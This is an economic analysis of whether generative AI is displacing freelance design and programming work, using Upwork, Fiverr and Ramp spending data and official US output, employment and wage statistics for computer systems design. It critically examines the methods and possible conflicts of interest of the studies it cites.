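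Chin and colleagues also looked for signs that clients use ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers. For each of 63 categories of work, they divided its share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A ratio above 1 means the category makes up a larger share of ChatGPT conversations than it did of Upwork posts. If ChatGPT replaces freelancers, categories with a high ratio should lose share on Upwork and those with a low ratio should gain it. From early 2023 to late 2025, 43 of the 63 categories followed this pattern. Another 14 lost share despite a low ratio, and 6 gained share despite a high one.

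If ChatGPT use were unrelated to hiring, we would expect about half the categories to fit by chance, so 43 is a clear though loose pattern. The true pattern may be stronger, because a category that happened to have unusually many posts in early 2023 would get a low ratio and also tend to lose share afterwards, which is the opposite of the pattern. Chin and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't identify a causal effect.

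Software doesn't fit the pattern well. Web development had the largest recent loss of share, yet it accounted for only 0.46 percent of ChatGPT conversations. One likely reason is that the conversations come from consumer accounts, while companies use business accounts and programmers do much of their AI work in dedicated coding tools. Clients may therefore be replacing web developers with AI even though few consumer ChatGPT conversations are about web development.

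### Is demand on Upwork holding steady?

All these figures are shares of posts, so they don't measure how many jobs clients posted. Graphic design's share fell from about 10.6 to 10.5 percent in a year. If total posts grew by 10 percent over that year, clients posted about 9 percent more graphic design jobs. If total posts fell by 20 percent, they posted about 21 percent fewer.

Chin and colleagues do not give the total number of Upwork posts, but they write that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. This implies that the total also fell, so a category that merely kept its share lost work. The comparison doesn't show how large the overall fall was or whether it continued into 2026.

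The report presents its results as good news for freelancers, consistent with businesses "continuing to hire freelancers" for implementation, production and delivery. Three of its six authors work for Upwork and three for OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, because Upwork earns its money from freelance contracts and OpenAI benefits from showing that its product does not put people out of work. The authors did publish figures that don't suit either employer, including the loss in web development and the 43 categories. But an outsider can't check the claim of continuing demand without the number of posts, which Upwork has and could release.

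The strongest evidence that AI creates new freelance work comes from job posts that mention AI, such as requests to build a chatbot or edit AI-generated video. Fixed-price budgets in these posts are about 52 percent higher than in other posts in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates are only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts work about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The higher budgets therefore seem to pay for bigger projects rather than higher hourly rates. Such work can add to a sector's sales even while AI takes over older tasks.

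How much AI-related posts raise the average budget depends on how common they are. Chin and colleagues report that these posts account for 13 percent of the appearances of task combinations established before generative AI, so they are probably a little over a tenth of all posts. If they would otherwise have had ordinary budgets, their extra 52 percent raises the average budget by 6 or 7 percent. That would offset a fall of about 6 percent in the number of fixed-price posts, but not a fall of 20 percent.

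The report likens the larger projects to the Jevons paradox, but that would require total hours or total spending to rise over time as the work got cheaper. The figures only compare AI-related posts with other posts from the same month, and clients with big budgets may be more likely to want AI features. Earlier Upwork research cited in the report found that small tasks that consist of running an AI tool were becoming more common but paid less.

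### Are clients less willing to pay for skill?

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) provides independent evidence from the same platform. It follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed about 2.26 million contracts between the start of 2021 and March 2026. It measures an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up by at least half. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by an estimated 7.0 percent relative to unexposed ones. The estimated fall was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters, from April 2025, so the gap was still widening. More than half the quarterly observations are zeros here too, so the actual percentage falls are probably larger.

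Translation is the most exposed category, with a score of 0.80. Web development scores 0.308 and most software development 0.053. Graphic design scores 0 because the scores consider only what a text model can do. The estimates assume a straight-line relationship between exposure and contracts, which implies a fall of about 3 percent for web developers, less than 1 percent for most other programmers, and no effect for designers because their score is 0. If image generators and coding agents took work from designers and programmers, they reduced contracts in the baseline groups, and the estimate understates the effect on translators and writers.

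Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied how clients choose between freelancers. They trained a model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would get, based on four parts of the freelancer's profile: self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate. They measured each part's contribution by fitting the model with all sixteen combinations of the four and averaging the difference that part made to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the first three, which they call human capital, fell by 7.8 percent in the most exposed categories, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 percent.

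Much of the 7.8 percent comes from the way the contributions are calculated, so it is not strong evidence that clients care less about skill. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so some of them have to fall when exposed freelancers get fewer contracts. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, so they also compared freelancers with stronger and weaker profiles directly. The advantage of a strong profile shrank by about 6 percent more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and by about 10 percent more in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, by 8 percent in the last four quarters, though the estimate for the whole period was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

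They then tested whether chance could produce these results by shuffling the exposure scores among the job categories 2,000 times. For the last four quarters, 17 percent of the shuffles produced a change in the advantage of a strong profile at least as large as the one found with the real scores, and 12 percent produced a shift towards cheaper freelancers at least as large. Neither result is convincing alone, but only 0.5 percent of the shuffles produced both, so the combination is harder to attribute to chance.

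If clients come to see freelancers as interchangeable, fees should fall towards what the cheapest acceptable person charges. That would reduce a sector's sales even if the number of contracts held steady. Interchangeability would also fit the finding by Hui and colleagues that a good record didn't protect freelancers. But for design and most software, this remains a guess, because their exposure scores are too low for the method to show much.

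### What freelancers notice

Interviews can reveal price changes that contract counts miss. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports interviews in which 30 Bangladeshi freelancers described their work between May and August 2025. Eleven worked mainly in design and media and nine in software development. Twenty-one said they used generative AI, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen said both.

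One of them, a former graphic designer, described an unwritten rule among his fellow freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. By 2025 people were charging $1, $2 or $3. He blamed first the newcomers who undercut everybody, and then AI and template websites such as Canva. A fall from $5 to $2 is a 60 percent cut, so clients would have to order two and a half times as many logos to keep designers' total sales the same. Another freelancer said that clients justified lower offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." This can push down her price even if the client never uses AI, as long as she believes the threat.

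Hourly rates can easily stay the same while the price of finished work falls. If a designer charges $20 an hour and AI cuts the time for a logo from three hours to 15 minutes, the logo's price drops from $60 to $5. Siddiq and Zhang's finding that individual freelancers' hourly rates varied little over five years is therefore compatible with much cheaper logos. Researchers would need the price of the same finished job over time to detect the change.

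In software, a web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a project with AI tools, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. These clients buy less work than before, but the work is harder, which would fit both the fall in posts that Demirci and colleagues found and the higher pay in those that remained. Harder work may not always bring higher fees, however. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) reports from interviews still in progress that clients pay freelancers less to correct AI output than they used to pay for original work.

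AI also affects prices indirectly, by leaving more freelancers competing for each job. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell substantially in the parts of a platform most exposed to ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that freelancers left too, but more slowly than demand fell.

Hasan's interviews show how prices can fall but not how often they do. He interviewed 30 people, most of them students he found through personal networks and Facebook groups. Only three described pressure on prices directly, and what the interviewees said about clients' motives is second-hand. Newcomers might have driven down the price of logos even without AI.

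### What job posts cannot show

A job post lists the work a client says they want and the budget they offer. The client may then hire nobody, pay more than planned or give the same freelancer five more jobs without posting again. Contract counts are a closer measure of actual work, but they count a $50 contract the same as a $5,000 one. Of the larger studies, only the one by Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' earnings, and its data stop in April 2023. Companies' payment records, such as those held by the corporate card provider Ramp, are a closer measure of what businesses spend.

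Work can also leave a platform without disappearing. A client may hire an agency, give the job to an employee, or pay a trusted freelancer directly to avoid fees. Hui and colleagues cannot see work outside Upwork, but they cite earlier evidence that few freelancers use several platforms at once and that clients don't readily switch between online and offline hiring. That makes it less likely that a mass move elsewhere explains the losses just after ChatGPT's release. It's weaker evidence for 2026, when an employee with AI can do jobs that used to need an outside specialist.

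Finally, the platforms are global. Many of the freelancers on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied live in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Eastern Europe, and their work for American clients was never part of US output. If a chatbot replaces a designer in Ohio, US design output falls by almost the whole fee. None of these studies separates the two cases, so the 17 percent fall in image posts doesn't show how much, if at all, American design output fell.

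## Where does the money go when firms stop hiring freelancers?

Freelance platforms record when a client stops hiring, but not what the client does with the money. Payment records can show both. Ramp handles its customers' card payments and bills, including payments to freelance marketplaces and AI companies.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, analysed spending by firms that were already buying freelance work in early 2022. Freelance marketplaces received 0.66 percent of the firms' spending at the end of 2021 and 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. For a firm that spends $1 million, this would mean cutting freelance spending from $6,600 to $1,400 and spending $28,500 on AI. Firms clearly moved away from the marketplaces as their AI spending grew, but the evidence that AI caused the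 move is much weaker. Most of the AI money can't have come from cuts to freelance spending.

### How the study works

Stevens, Ramp's director of applied sciences, analyzed card payments and bank transfers from mid-2021 to September 2025. His sample included firms that spent at least $2,500 in two consecutive months of 2021 and paid at least one of seven freelance marketplaces (Upwork, Fiverr, Toptal, PeoplePerHour, Arc, MarketerHire and Catalant) in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The study does not separate design and programming from the writing, marketing and consulting that these sites also sell.

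The marketplaces' share of the firms' spending through Ramp fell more sharply than the dollars spent on them. Those dollars began to fall only around the third quarter of 2024. Before that, the share fell because the firms' total spending through Ramp was growing faster than their marketplace spending. For example, when a firm starts paying its rent through Ramp, the marketplaces' share falls even if the firm hires as many freelancers as before.

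Stevens then estimated how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance work. He sorted the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that heavy users had the most to gain from trying AI. He then used difference-in-differences to compare the heavier users with the lightest. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more among the heaviest users than among the lightest, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 percentage points more.

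The replacement rate is the extra AI spending divided by the extra fall in freelance spending. Stevens reports that the heaviest users spent $0.03 more on AI for each dollar they stopped spending on freelance marketplaces, while the next group spent $0.30 more. He thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

### How many clients would have left anyway?

The sample excludes firms that first hired a freelancer in 2023, so it can lose clients but not gain new ones. Any group of customers chosen this way shrinks over time. For example, most people who ate at a particular restaurant in June 2022 have probably stopped going there, even if it is still full every night.

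More than half of the firms that paid a freelance marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none in the second quarter of 2025. Losing 21 percent of clients each year would produce that result, and the marketplaces would not shrink if new clients replaced the ones that left. Stevens does not report how many clients left in a normal year before ChatGPT, so we cannot tell whether 21 percent is unusual.

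Moretti (2026), in *What the jobs report won't show*, reports newer figures from Stevens and describes the shift as accelerating. By the first quarter of 2026, 58.5 percent of the firms had stopped, about eight points more than in the second quarter of 2025. But a constant rate of loss would produce the same increase. If 50.5 percent of firms stop within three years, the same yearly rate among those remaining brings the total to 58.5 percent nine months later. Losses often slow over time because the least committed firms leave first, so a constant rate may reflect some underlying acceleration, but probably not a dramatic one.

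The spending figures better fit an accelerating decline. The marketplaces' share fell from 0.14 to 0.10 percent in two quarters, a decline of about 15 percent a quarter, compared with about 10 percent a quarter before.

Even without AI, the share of spending that goes to freelancers would fall further at the firms that use them most. A firm that spends 40 percent of its budget on freelancers can cut that share by 15 points just by finishing a project, whereas a firm that spends 1 percent can't. Comparing heavy and light users therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of ordinary turnover.

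The firms' marketplace share was already falling before ChatGPT, and was significantly higher in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022. Stevens acknowledges this pre-trend but replies that the later drop was much larger and lasted. That gives his reading some support, but ordinary turnover would also remove far more clients in three years than in a few months.

### Is AI really 33 times cheaper?

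At $0.03 of AI per dollar of freelance work, AI would be 33 times cheaper. Stevens puts the figure at 20 to 25 times, and *AI's first substitution*, an article by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, puts it at roughly 25. The changes of 0.8 and 15 points imply about $0.05 per dollar, which would make AI 19 times cheaper. These differences are too large to come from rounding.

The descriptions of the four groups don't agree either. Stevens calls them quartiles, which would each contain a quarter of the firms, but defines the top one as firms that made at least 75 percent of their purchases on marketplaces. A quarter of the firms are unlikely to have done so, because marketplaces received only 0.66 percent of the whole sample's spending. If the 75 percent definition is right, the $0.03 comes from a small number of unusual firms that used Ramp for little except paying freelancers. Ordinary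 quartiles seem more likely, because the next group's marketplace share fell by only 2 points. The fall would have been much larger if those firms had made 50 to 75 percent of their purchases on marketplaces and close to half of them had stopped.

A more serious problem is that AI spending hardly varied with how much freelance work firms cut. In the group where the marketplaces' share fell by 2 points, the $0.30 rate implies that the AI share rose by about 0.6 points. Among the heaviest users, the marketplaces' share fell by 15 points, but the AI share rose by only 0.8 points. If these firms were buying AI to replace freelancers, those that replaced more should have bought much more of it. A simpler explanation is that firms bought similar amounts of AI however much freelance work they cut. The rate would then be low among the heaviest users mainly because they had more freelance spending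 to lose.

The method also leaves out any growth in AI spending that all the groups share. If the AI share rose by 2 points among the lightest users and 2.8 among the heaviest, the calculation would include only the 0.8-point difference.

The AI bill is only part of the cost of replacing a freelancer, because somebody has to write the requests, check the results and fix the mistakes. Suppose a firm replaces $100,000 of freelance work with $3,000 of AI and a quarter of the time of an employee who costs $100,000 a year. The replacement costs $28,000, or 28% of what the firm spent on freelancers. Stevens notes that he cannot observe extra engineering staff or the cost of running AI systems.

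### Most of the AI spending was new

The firm with a $1 million budget saved $5,200 on freelance marketplaces and spent $28,500 on AI. Even if all of those savings had gone to OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have covered only 18 percent of the AI bill. At Stevens's replacement rates, doing $5,200 worth of freelance work with AI would cost $156 to $1,560, or roughly 0.5 to 5.5 percent of the bill.

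The gap has since widened. According to Moretti, the AI share rose by more than 3 points in two quarters, reaching 5.98 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while the marketplaces' share fell by 0.04 points. By then these firms had almost no freelance spending left to replace.

Firms also buy AI for many reasons other than replacing freelancers. A bank may give coding tools to its own developers, and a company that sells a customer-service chatbot may pay OpenAI for every answer the chatbot gives.

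Firms actually spent more on AI than Stevens measured, because he left out Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose AI sales he could not reliably separate from their other sales. He also left out specialist image generators such as Midjourney, so a firm that replaced its illustrator with Midjourney would appear in his data to have cut freelance spending without buying any AI.

### What Upwork and Fiverr report

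The marketplaces' results include new clients, so they are a good check on how much of the decline is client turnover. Upwork (2025) reported that clients spent $1,017.7 million through the platform (its "gross services volume") in the third quarter of 2025, up 1.9 percent on a year earlier. In that quarter, the last in Stevens's original data, marketplace spending by Ramp's customers was still shrinking. Upwork's active clients had fallen 7 percent, to 794,000, but those who stayed or joined spent enough to make up for it.

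In 2026 total spending on Upwork began to fall too, and sales on Fiverr fell faster.

| Change from a year earlier | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork: total client spending | −3.6% | −10.2% |
| Upwork: active clients | −4% | about −10% |
| Upwork: spending per client | +5% | +8% |
| Fiverr: marketplace revenue | −15.5% | −24.7% |
| Fiverr: active buyers | −21.9% | −25.8% |
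| Fiverr: spending per buyer | +15.6% | +12.9% |

The second-quarter figures come from the results of Upwork (2026) and Fiverr (2026). For the third quarter, Upwork (2026) reported total spending of $914 million, and Edgeman (2026) summarised Fiverr's results in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The 10 percent fall in Upwork's clients is calculated from spending per client, which was $5,418 over what appears to be twelve months and implies about 717,000 clients.

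Total spending is a better measure than Upwork's revenue, which fell by only 8 percent because the company kept a little more of each dollar clients spent. Upwork also reported that spending per contract rose by 9 percent, so if total spending fell by 10 percent, the number of contracts must have fallen by about 18 percent. Chin and colleagues published shares of posts, which could not show a fall like this.

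AI-related work is growing on Upwork, but not by enough to make up for the decline in other work. Clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent. Spending on all other freelancers fell 15 percent, from about $945 million to $802 million. The true fall in non-AI work may be smaller, because a web developer who adds an AI skill to a profile could move existing work into the AI category.

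Spending on small jobs on Fiverr is falling faster than spending on large ones is growing. Orders of $1,000 or more in programming and in design grew by about 15 percent over the latest twelve months, according to Edgeman. But orders of that size make up only 16 percent of the value of completed projects in all categories. Total spending, calculated as the number of buyers times spending per buyer, fell by about 16 percent. Even if large projects in every category had grown by 15 percent, spending on smaller jobs would have had to fall by about a fifth to produce that decline.

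Both companies say AI is taking over simple work. In November 2025, Fiverr (2025) still described AI-related categories as a source of growth. By July 2026, it was blaming rapid AI adoption for the loss of small jobs and lowering its revenue forecast.

Both companies also blame changes in online search. People increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of using a search engine, so fewer of them come across a freelance site. Some then make a logo with the assistant, which is displacement. Others hire a designer they found elsewhere, so Fiverr loses a sale but the design sector doesn't. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, told investors, "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem." He has a reason to prefer that explanation, since a company can fix its marketing more easily than it can bring back demand for $5 logos. Neither company says how much of the decline comes from each cause.

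The decline is still tiny compared with the sectors' output. Clients spent about $3.9 billion on Upwork in the twelve months to September 2026. That total, which covers every kind of work and freelancers in every country, equals only 0.7 percent of the value added of the US computer systems design industry in 2024. Even if Upwork closed, that industry's share of GDP would not visibly change. Upwork's results matter as an early sign of what clients may later do with agencies and employees.

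### Where a saved dollar can go

Suppose a firm stops paying a freelance designer $1,000 a month. An AI vendor may get some of that money, but at most $300 if Stevens's rates are even roughly right. The other $700 or more can go to several places, with different effects on GDP.

Some of the money may go to software companies that aren't on Stevens's list of AI vendors, as when a café owner makes menus in Canva instead of ordering them on Fiverr. Higher revenue at design-software companies could reflect this switch, but it could also reflect a boom in professional design, because professional designers use many of the same programs. Fiverr also sells software to online shops. Its services revenue, which includes that software, rose by $1.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, while its marketplace revenue fell by $18 million. However, the shop owners may never have hired designers on Fiverr.

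Some of the money may go to the firm's own staff. A marketing assistant may take over the design work with an AI tool. If the assistant had time to spare, the firm pays nothing extra. If the firm raises the assistant's pay or hires another assistant, part of the $1,000 becomes wages in the firm's own industry.

If the firm hires an agency or pays the same freelancer directly, the marketplace loses the whole $1,000, but designers may lose none of it. Revenue at agencies and IT service firms could also grow while Upwork shrinks, even if clients buy the same total amount of design and software work.

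The firm can keep the saving as profit, or competition may force it to lower its prices, which leaves its customers with more to spend on other things. Kharazian writes that companies are "keeping or re-investing the savings", but he gives no data. Ramp's payment records show what a firm buys, but distinguishing profit from lower prices also requires data on the firm's sales and prices.

The firm may spend the money on other purchases, such as advertising, travel or a larger software project. If it spends the money on software, the design sector loses $1,000 and the software sector may gain it. Stevens could test for this by tracking each firm's other payments, since Ramp already identifies the suppliers. He reports only payments to the marketplaces and the two AI vendors, which leaves at least 70 cents of each saved dollar unaccounted for.

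## What do official employment and output figures show so far?

The national accounts cover agencies, IT service firms and software companies as well as freelancers, so a project that moves from Upwork to an agency stays in the total. In these accounts, US computer systems design has stayed at about 1.8 percent of output since ChatGPT came out. Its value added grew slightly faster than GDP between 2022 and 2024, although its payrolls have shrunk by about 5 percent. The sector's share of output had been rising for most of the previous 20 years, so a flat share may already be a loss relative to that trend.

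### The share since 1997

The industry's value added rose 13.4 percent, from $460.6 billion in 2022 to $522.2 billion in 2024, according to FRED. GDP in current prices rose about 12 percent over the same period. The table shows each year's value added as a share of that year's GDP.

| Year | Value added ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 75.5 | 0.88% |
| 2000 | 114.1 | 1.11% |
| 2001 | 118.2 | 1.12% |
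| 2002 | 110.2 | 1.01% |
| 2003 | 115.8 | 1.01% |
| 2004 | 122.9 | 1.01% |
| 2007 | 167.1 | 1.15% |
| 2010 | 202.9 | 1.35% |
| 2012 | 252.7 | 1.55% |
| 2014 | 267.5 | 1.52% |
| 2016 | 307.6 | 1.64% |
| 2019 | 378.6 | 1.76% |
| 2020 | 393.5 | 1.84% |
| 2021 | 436.1 | 1.84% |
| 2022 | 460.6 | 1.77% |
| 2023 | 492.5 | 1.77% |
| 2024 | 522.2 | 1.78% |

Between 2010 and 2019, the share rose by about 0.045 percentage points a year. At that pace it would have reached 1.99 percent in 2024, about 0.2 points, or $59 billion, above the actual figure. AI can't explain most of this gap, because more than half of it already existed in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only a month before that year ended. The gap widened by about 0.08 points, worth $22 billion, after 2022.

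The drop in 2022 was mostly due to inflation. The current-price output of all nonfarm businesses rose 10.4 percent that year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross value added* (2026) series, largely because prices rose quickly. Value added in computer systems design rose only 5.6 percent, and the industry's measured prices fell. Its share therefore fell even though its measured volume of output grew almost 10 percent.

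The earlier trend is also an unreliable guide to what would have happened without AI, because two or three flat years are not unusual for this industry. The share fell slightly between 2012 and 2014, long before generative AI, and then started rising again.

Even the direction of the change in the industry's share since 2022 is uncertain, because the figures in the table predate BEA's September 2026 update. If the update lowered the industry's value added for 2024 by 1 percent and changed nothing else, the small gain in share would become a small loss.

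### Growth in 2025 and early 2026

Computer systems design made up 22 percent of the wider professional, scientific and technical services sector in 2024. The wider sector's value added rose 5.9 percent in 2025, to $2,494 billion, according to FRED. Nonfarm business output rose 5.1 percent.

These totals are consistent with quite different outcomes in computer systems design. If it grew by 5.1 percent and kept its share of business output, the rest of the wider sector grew by 6.1 percent, the same as in 2024. If it didn't grow at all, the rest grew by 7.6 percent, still less than in 2023. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) based this early estimate for 2025 on quarterly data alone, and the federal government shutdown in October and November 2025 delayed many of the bureau's main sources for the third quarter.

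The industry is probably growing. Its revenue was $191.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 6.2 percent from a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5415* (2026). Business output grew a little more slowly in 2025, so the industry probably kept its share that year.

However, most of the growth came in the middle of 2025. The Census Bureau estimates that seasonally adjusted revenue grew 3.5 percent in the second quarter of 2025, 1.7 percent in the third, 0.2 percent in the fourth and 0.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. An economy growing 5 percent a year in current prices grows about 1.2 percent a quarter, so the industry fell behind in the last two quarters. If its value added grew at the pace of those two quarters for a full year, its share of economic output would fall from 1.78 to about 1.73 percent.

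This is the first official figure that points towards a falling share, but two quarters are weak evidence. The slowdown followed an unusually strong spring, and the Census Bureau revises its figures. In March 2026, it reported that revenue fell 0.1 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, but by June it had revised this to a rise of 0.2 percent.

Revenue can also grow faster than value added. Suppose an IT firm pays an AI company $10,000 for the model behind a client's website chatbot and passes that cost on to the client. The firm's revenue rises by $10,000, but its value added doesn't change. If firms are reselling more AI services each year, part of the 6.2 percent growth is value added by other industries.

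Software publishing is harder to track after 2023 because the available quarterly figures cover the whole information sector. That sector's share of GDP rose from 5.4 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.6 percent in the fourth, according to FRED, though because of rounding the true increase could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. The sector was also one of the main contributors to real GDP growth in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

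These figures show no sign that AI is shrinking the information sector, but software publishing made up only about a fifth of that sector in 2023. The rest includes telecommunications, film, broadcasting, cloud storage and web portals. Cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers could raise the sector's share even while ordinary software companies lose customers.

Design is too small to noticeably affect any of these totals. If a quarter of its roughly $20 billion payroll disappeared in one year, growth in professional, scientific and technical services would be only 0.2 percentage points lower. The output figures therefore can't show whether US design work has fallen as it has on freelance platforms.

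### How many jobs has the industry lost?

Computer systems design had 2,366,400 payroll jobs in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026). That is 29,300 fewer than a year earlier, a 1.2 percent drop. The figures exclude freelancers.

The decline in computer systems design employment began well before that. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared sectors, employment in the industry had fallen by 5 percent since ChatGPT's release, while total US employment had grown by about 2.5 percent. Employment in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI had fallen by 1 percent, so computer systems design lost a larger share of its jobs than the most exposed sectors did overall.

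Revisions to the job estimates are almost as large as the past year's decline. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that the industry had 2,417,600 jobs in August 2025. By May, it had lowered that estimate by 23,600, to 2,394,000. BLS surveys a sample of employers each month, then once a year adjusts the results to match unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all payroll jobs. This yearly adjustment probably accounts for most of the revision.

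BLS has not yet made that adjustment to the July 2026 figure. Lowering the figure by another 23,600 would increase the loss over the year to about 53,000 jobs, while raising it by the same amount would reduce the loss to about 6,000. The decline since 2022 is much more certain because it is 5 percent of the industry's jobs, or roughly 125,000, which is about five times the size of the revision.

Single months are even less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that, before seasonal adjustment, the industry lost 38,900 jobs in September 2026 and gained 38,300 in October. The September loss was larger than the loss over the whole year to July.

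Coding agents improved rapidly through 2025 and 2026, but the industry's job losses slowed from about 3,800 a month between April 2025 and March 2026 to about 800 a month between March and July 2026. If coding agents were the main cause, losses should have accelerated. AI may still have removed jobs while other work, such as connecting AI systems to company records, added them.

A fall in the industry's jobs is also different from a fall in programmers' jobs. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* describes a Federal Reserve Board study of programming-heavy occupations, which employ about 3.7 percent of US workers. Job growth in these occupations slowed after ChatGPT's release but did not stop. They account for only about 45 percent of workers in IT services.

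The two findings can both be true if clients are moving programming work in-house and the IT firms that lose it lay off project managers and salespeople as well as programmers. The household survey behind the Federal Reserve study also includes self-employed people, so it still counts a developer who leaves an IT firm to freelance.

### More output from fewer people

The industry's revenue rose about 6 percent in the year to early 2026, while its jobs fell 1 to 2 percent. Revenue per job therefore rose about 8 percent.

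Real output per employee in the whole US technology sector grew by 2.9 percent a quarter in 2025, or about 12 percent a year, according to the consulting firm Deloitte. Between 2010 and 2019, it grew by 1.4 percent a quarter. Data processing and internet publishing had the largest gains since 2023, followed by computer systems design. The comparison depends on software price indexes, which are difficult to construct.

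Output in computer systems design also grew faster than labour before generative AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) divides each industry's growth into contributions from additional labour, additional capital and total factor productivity, which is the growth that the other two don't explain. From 1997 to 2024, the industry added 0.128 percentage points a year to US growth. Productivity accounted for more than half of that, at 0.073 points, while labour accounted for 0.048 and capital for 0.007.

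The account also compares industries by how much they use AI. Nine of the 11 heaviest users had faster productivity growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. The account does not claim that AI caused this. The period starts before ChatGPT was released, and the heavy users include technology industries whose productivity might have grown quickly without AI.

American businesses have also kept adding software. Software that businesses use as an asset contributed 0.29 percentage points a year to US growth between 2021 and 2024, up from 0.19 between 1997 and 2021. Over the same periods, the contribution of computers and communications equipment fell by more than half. Businesses were therefore still finding uses for more software, though part of the increase came from software that their own staff wrote.

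According to Ngai and Pissarides's formula, rapid productivity growth should change an industry's share of output unless the elasticity of substitution is close to 1. The steady share since 2022 could mean that the elasticity is near 1, or that it is lower and growing demand for software offset the fall in share. In the first case, further productivity growth would not change the share, while in the second, the share would start to fall once demand growth slowed.

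### Has pay turned into profit?

If AI lets IT firms lay off developers and keep charging the same fees, employees' pay should fall as a share of value added. FRED's compensation figures show only a small decline up to 2024.

| Year | Growth in value added | Growth in pay | Pay as a share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.9% | not shown | 83.2% |
| 2021 | 10.8% | 14.7% | 86.1% |
| 2022 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 86.3% |
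| 2023 | 6.9% | 4.9% | 84.7% |
| 2024 | 6.0% | 6.7% | 85.2% |

Pay's share of value added fell by 1.6 percentage points in 2023 and recovered about a third of that loss in 2024. It was still 1.1 points below its 2022 level, a difference worth just under $6 billion. The rest of value added, which is mostly surplus and includes freelancers' income, rose from $62.9 billion to $77.1 billion from 2022 to 2024.

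The industry went through a much larger shift after the dot-com boom. Employment fell 13 percent, from 1,304,000 in 2001 to 1,130,000 in 2003, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees* (2025). Wages and salaries fell from $100.6 billion in 2000 to $84.7 billion in 2003, according to the Bureau's *Wage and salary accruals* (2025). Value added was slightly higher in 2003 than in 2000, so wages and salaries fell from 88 to 73 percent of it. Part of this drop is misleading because US wage statistics include employees' gains from exercising stock options, which were unusually large in 2000.

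That slump reduced the industry's share of GDP by a tenth in one year, from 1.12 to 1.01 percent, and the share didn't recover until 2007. An ordinary downturn can therefore cause a larger drop than any in the figures since 2022. The slump also shows that jobs are a poor guide to output, since employment fell by 13 percent between 2001 and 2003 while value added fell by only 2 percent.

Wages for people still working in computer systems design rose 16.7 percent between fall 2022 and early 2026, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, according to figures from Davis of the Dallas Fed in Fortune (2026).

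Average wages can rise without anyone getting a raise if the people who leave earn less than those who stay. Suppose a team has eight senior developers on $150,000 and two juniors on $80,000, for an average salary of $136,000. If the firm dismisses the juniors, the average rises by 10 percent to $150,000, but total payroll falls by 12 percent.

This effect is probably small for the industry as a whole. The industry has lost 5 percent of its jobs since 2022. If those jobs all paid only 60 percent of the average wage, losing them would have raised the average by about 2 percent. That leaves most of the 9-point gap between the industry's wage growth and the nation's unexplained, unless firms also hired seniors where they used to hire juniors. Employers seem to be paying more for experience, which suggests that clients still want skilled work.

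### Are young developers losing out?

The Dallas Fed suggests that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge gained through experience. For example, a new graduate and a developer with ten years at the same bank both know how to write a sorting function, but only the developer knows which old system will break if somebody changes the customer database. If this is right, AI should hurt junior developers and help senior ones.

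The evidence on young workers fits this, but the effect is modest. Among workers aged 20 to 24, the share employed in the occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, according to a separate Dallas Fed analysis. Young workers in these occupations did not become more likely to lose their jobs and become unemployed, and unemployed young people's chances of finding work don't explain the decline either. A likely explanation is that some graduates never got a first job in the field.

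These occupations include a lot of software work. Another Dallas Fed study measures exposure by the tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for, and puts software development and web design among the most exposed occupations. By contrast, the scores Siddiq and Zhang used for freelancers rated most software development as barely exposed.

Some employers are hiring beginners anyway. According to Fortune, IBM announced in early 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring, including for software developers. *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that smaller businesses are making up for some of the lost entry-level hiring. If these businesses are outside the software industry, young developers could find work while computer systems design keeps shrinking.

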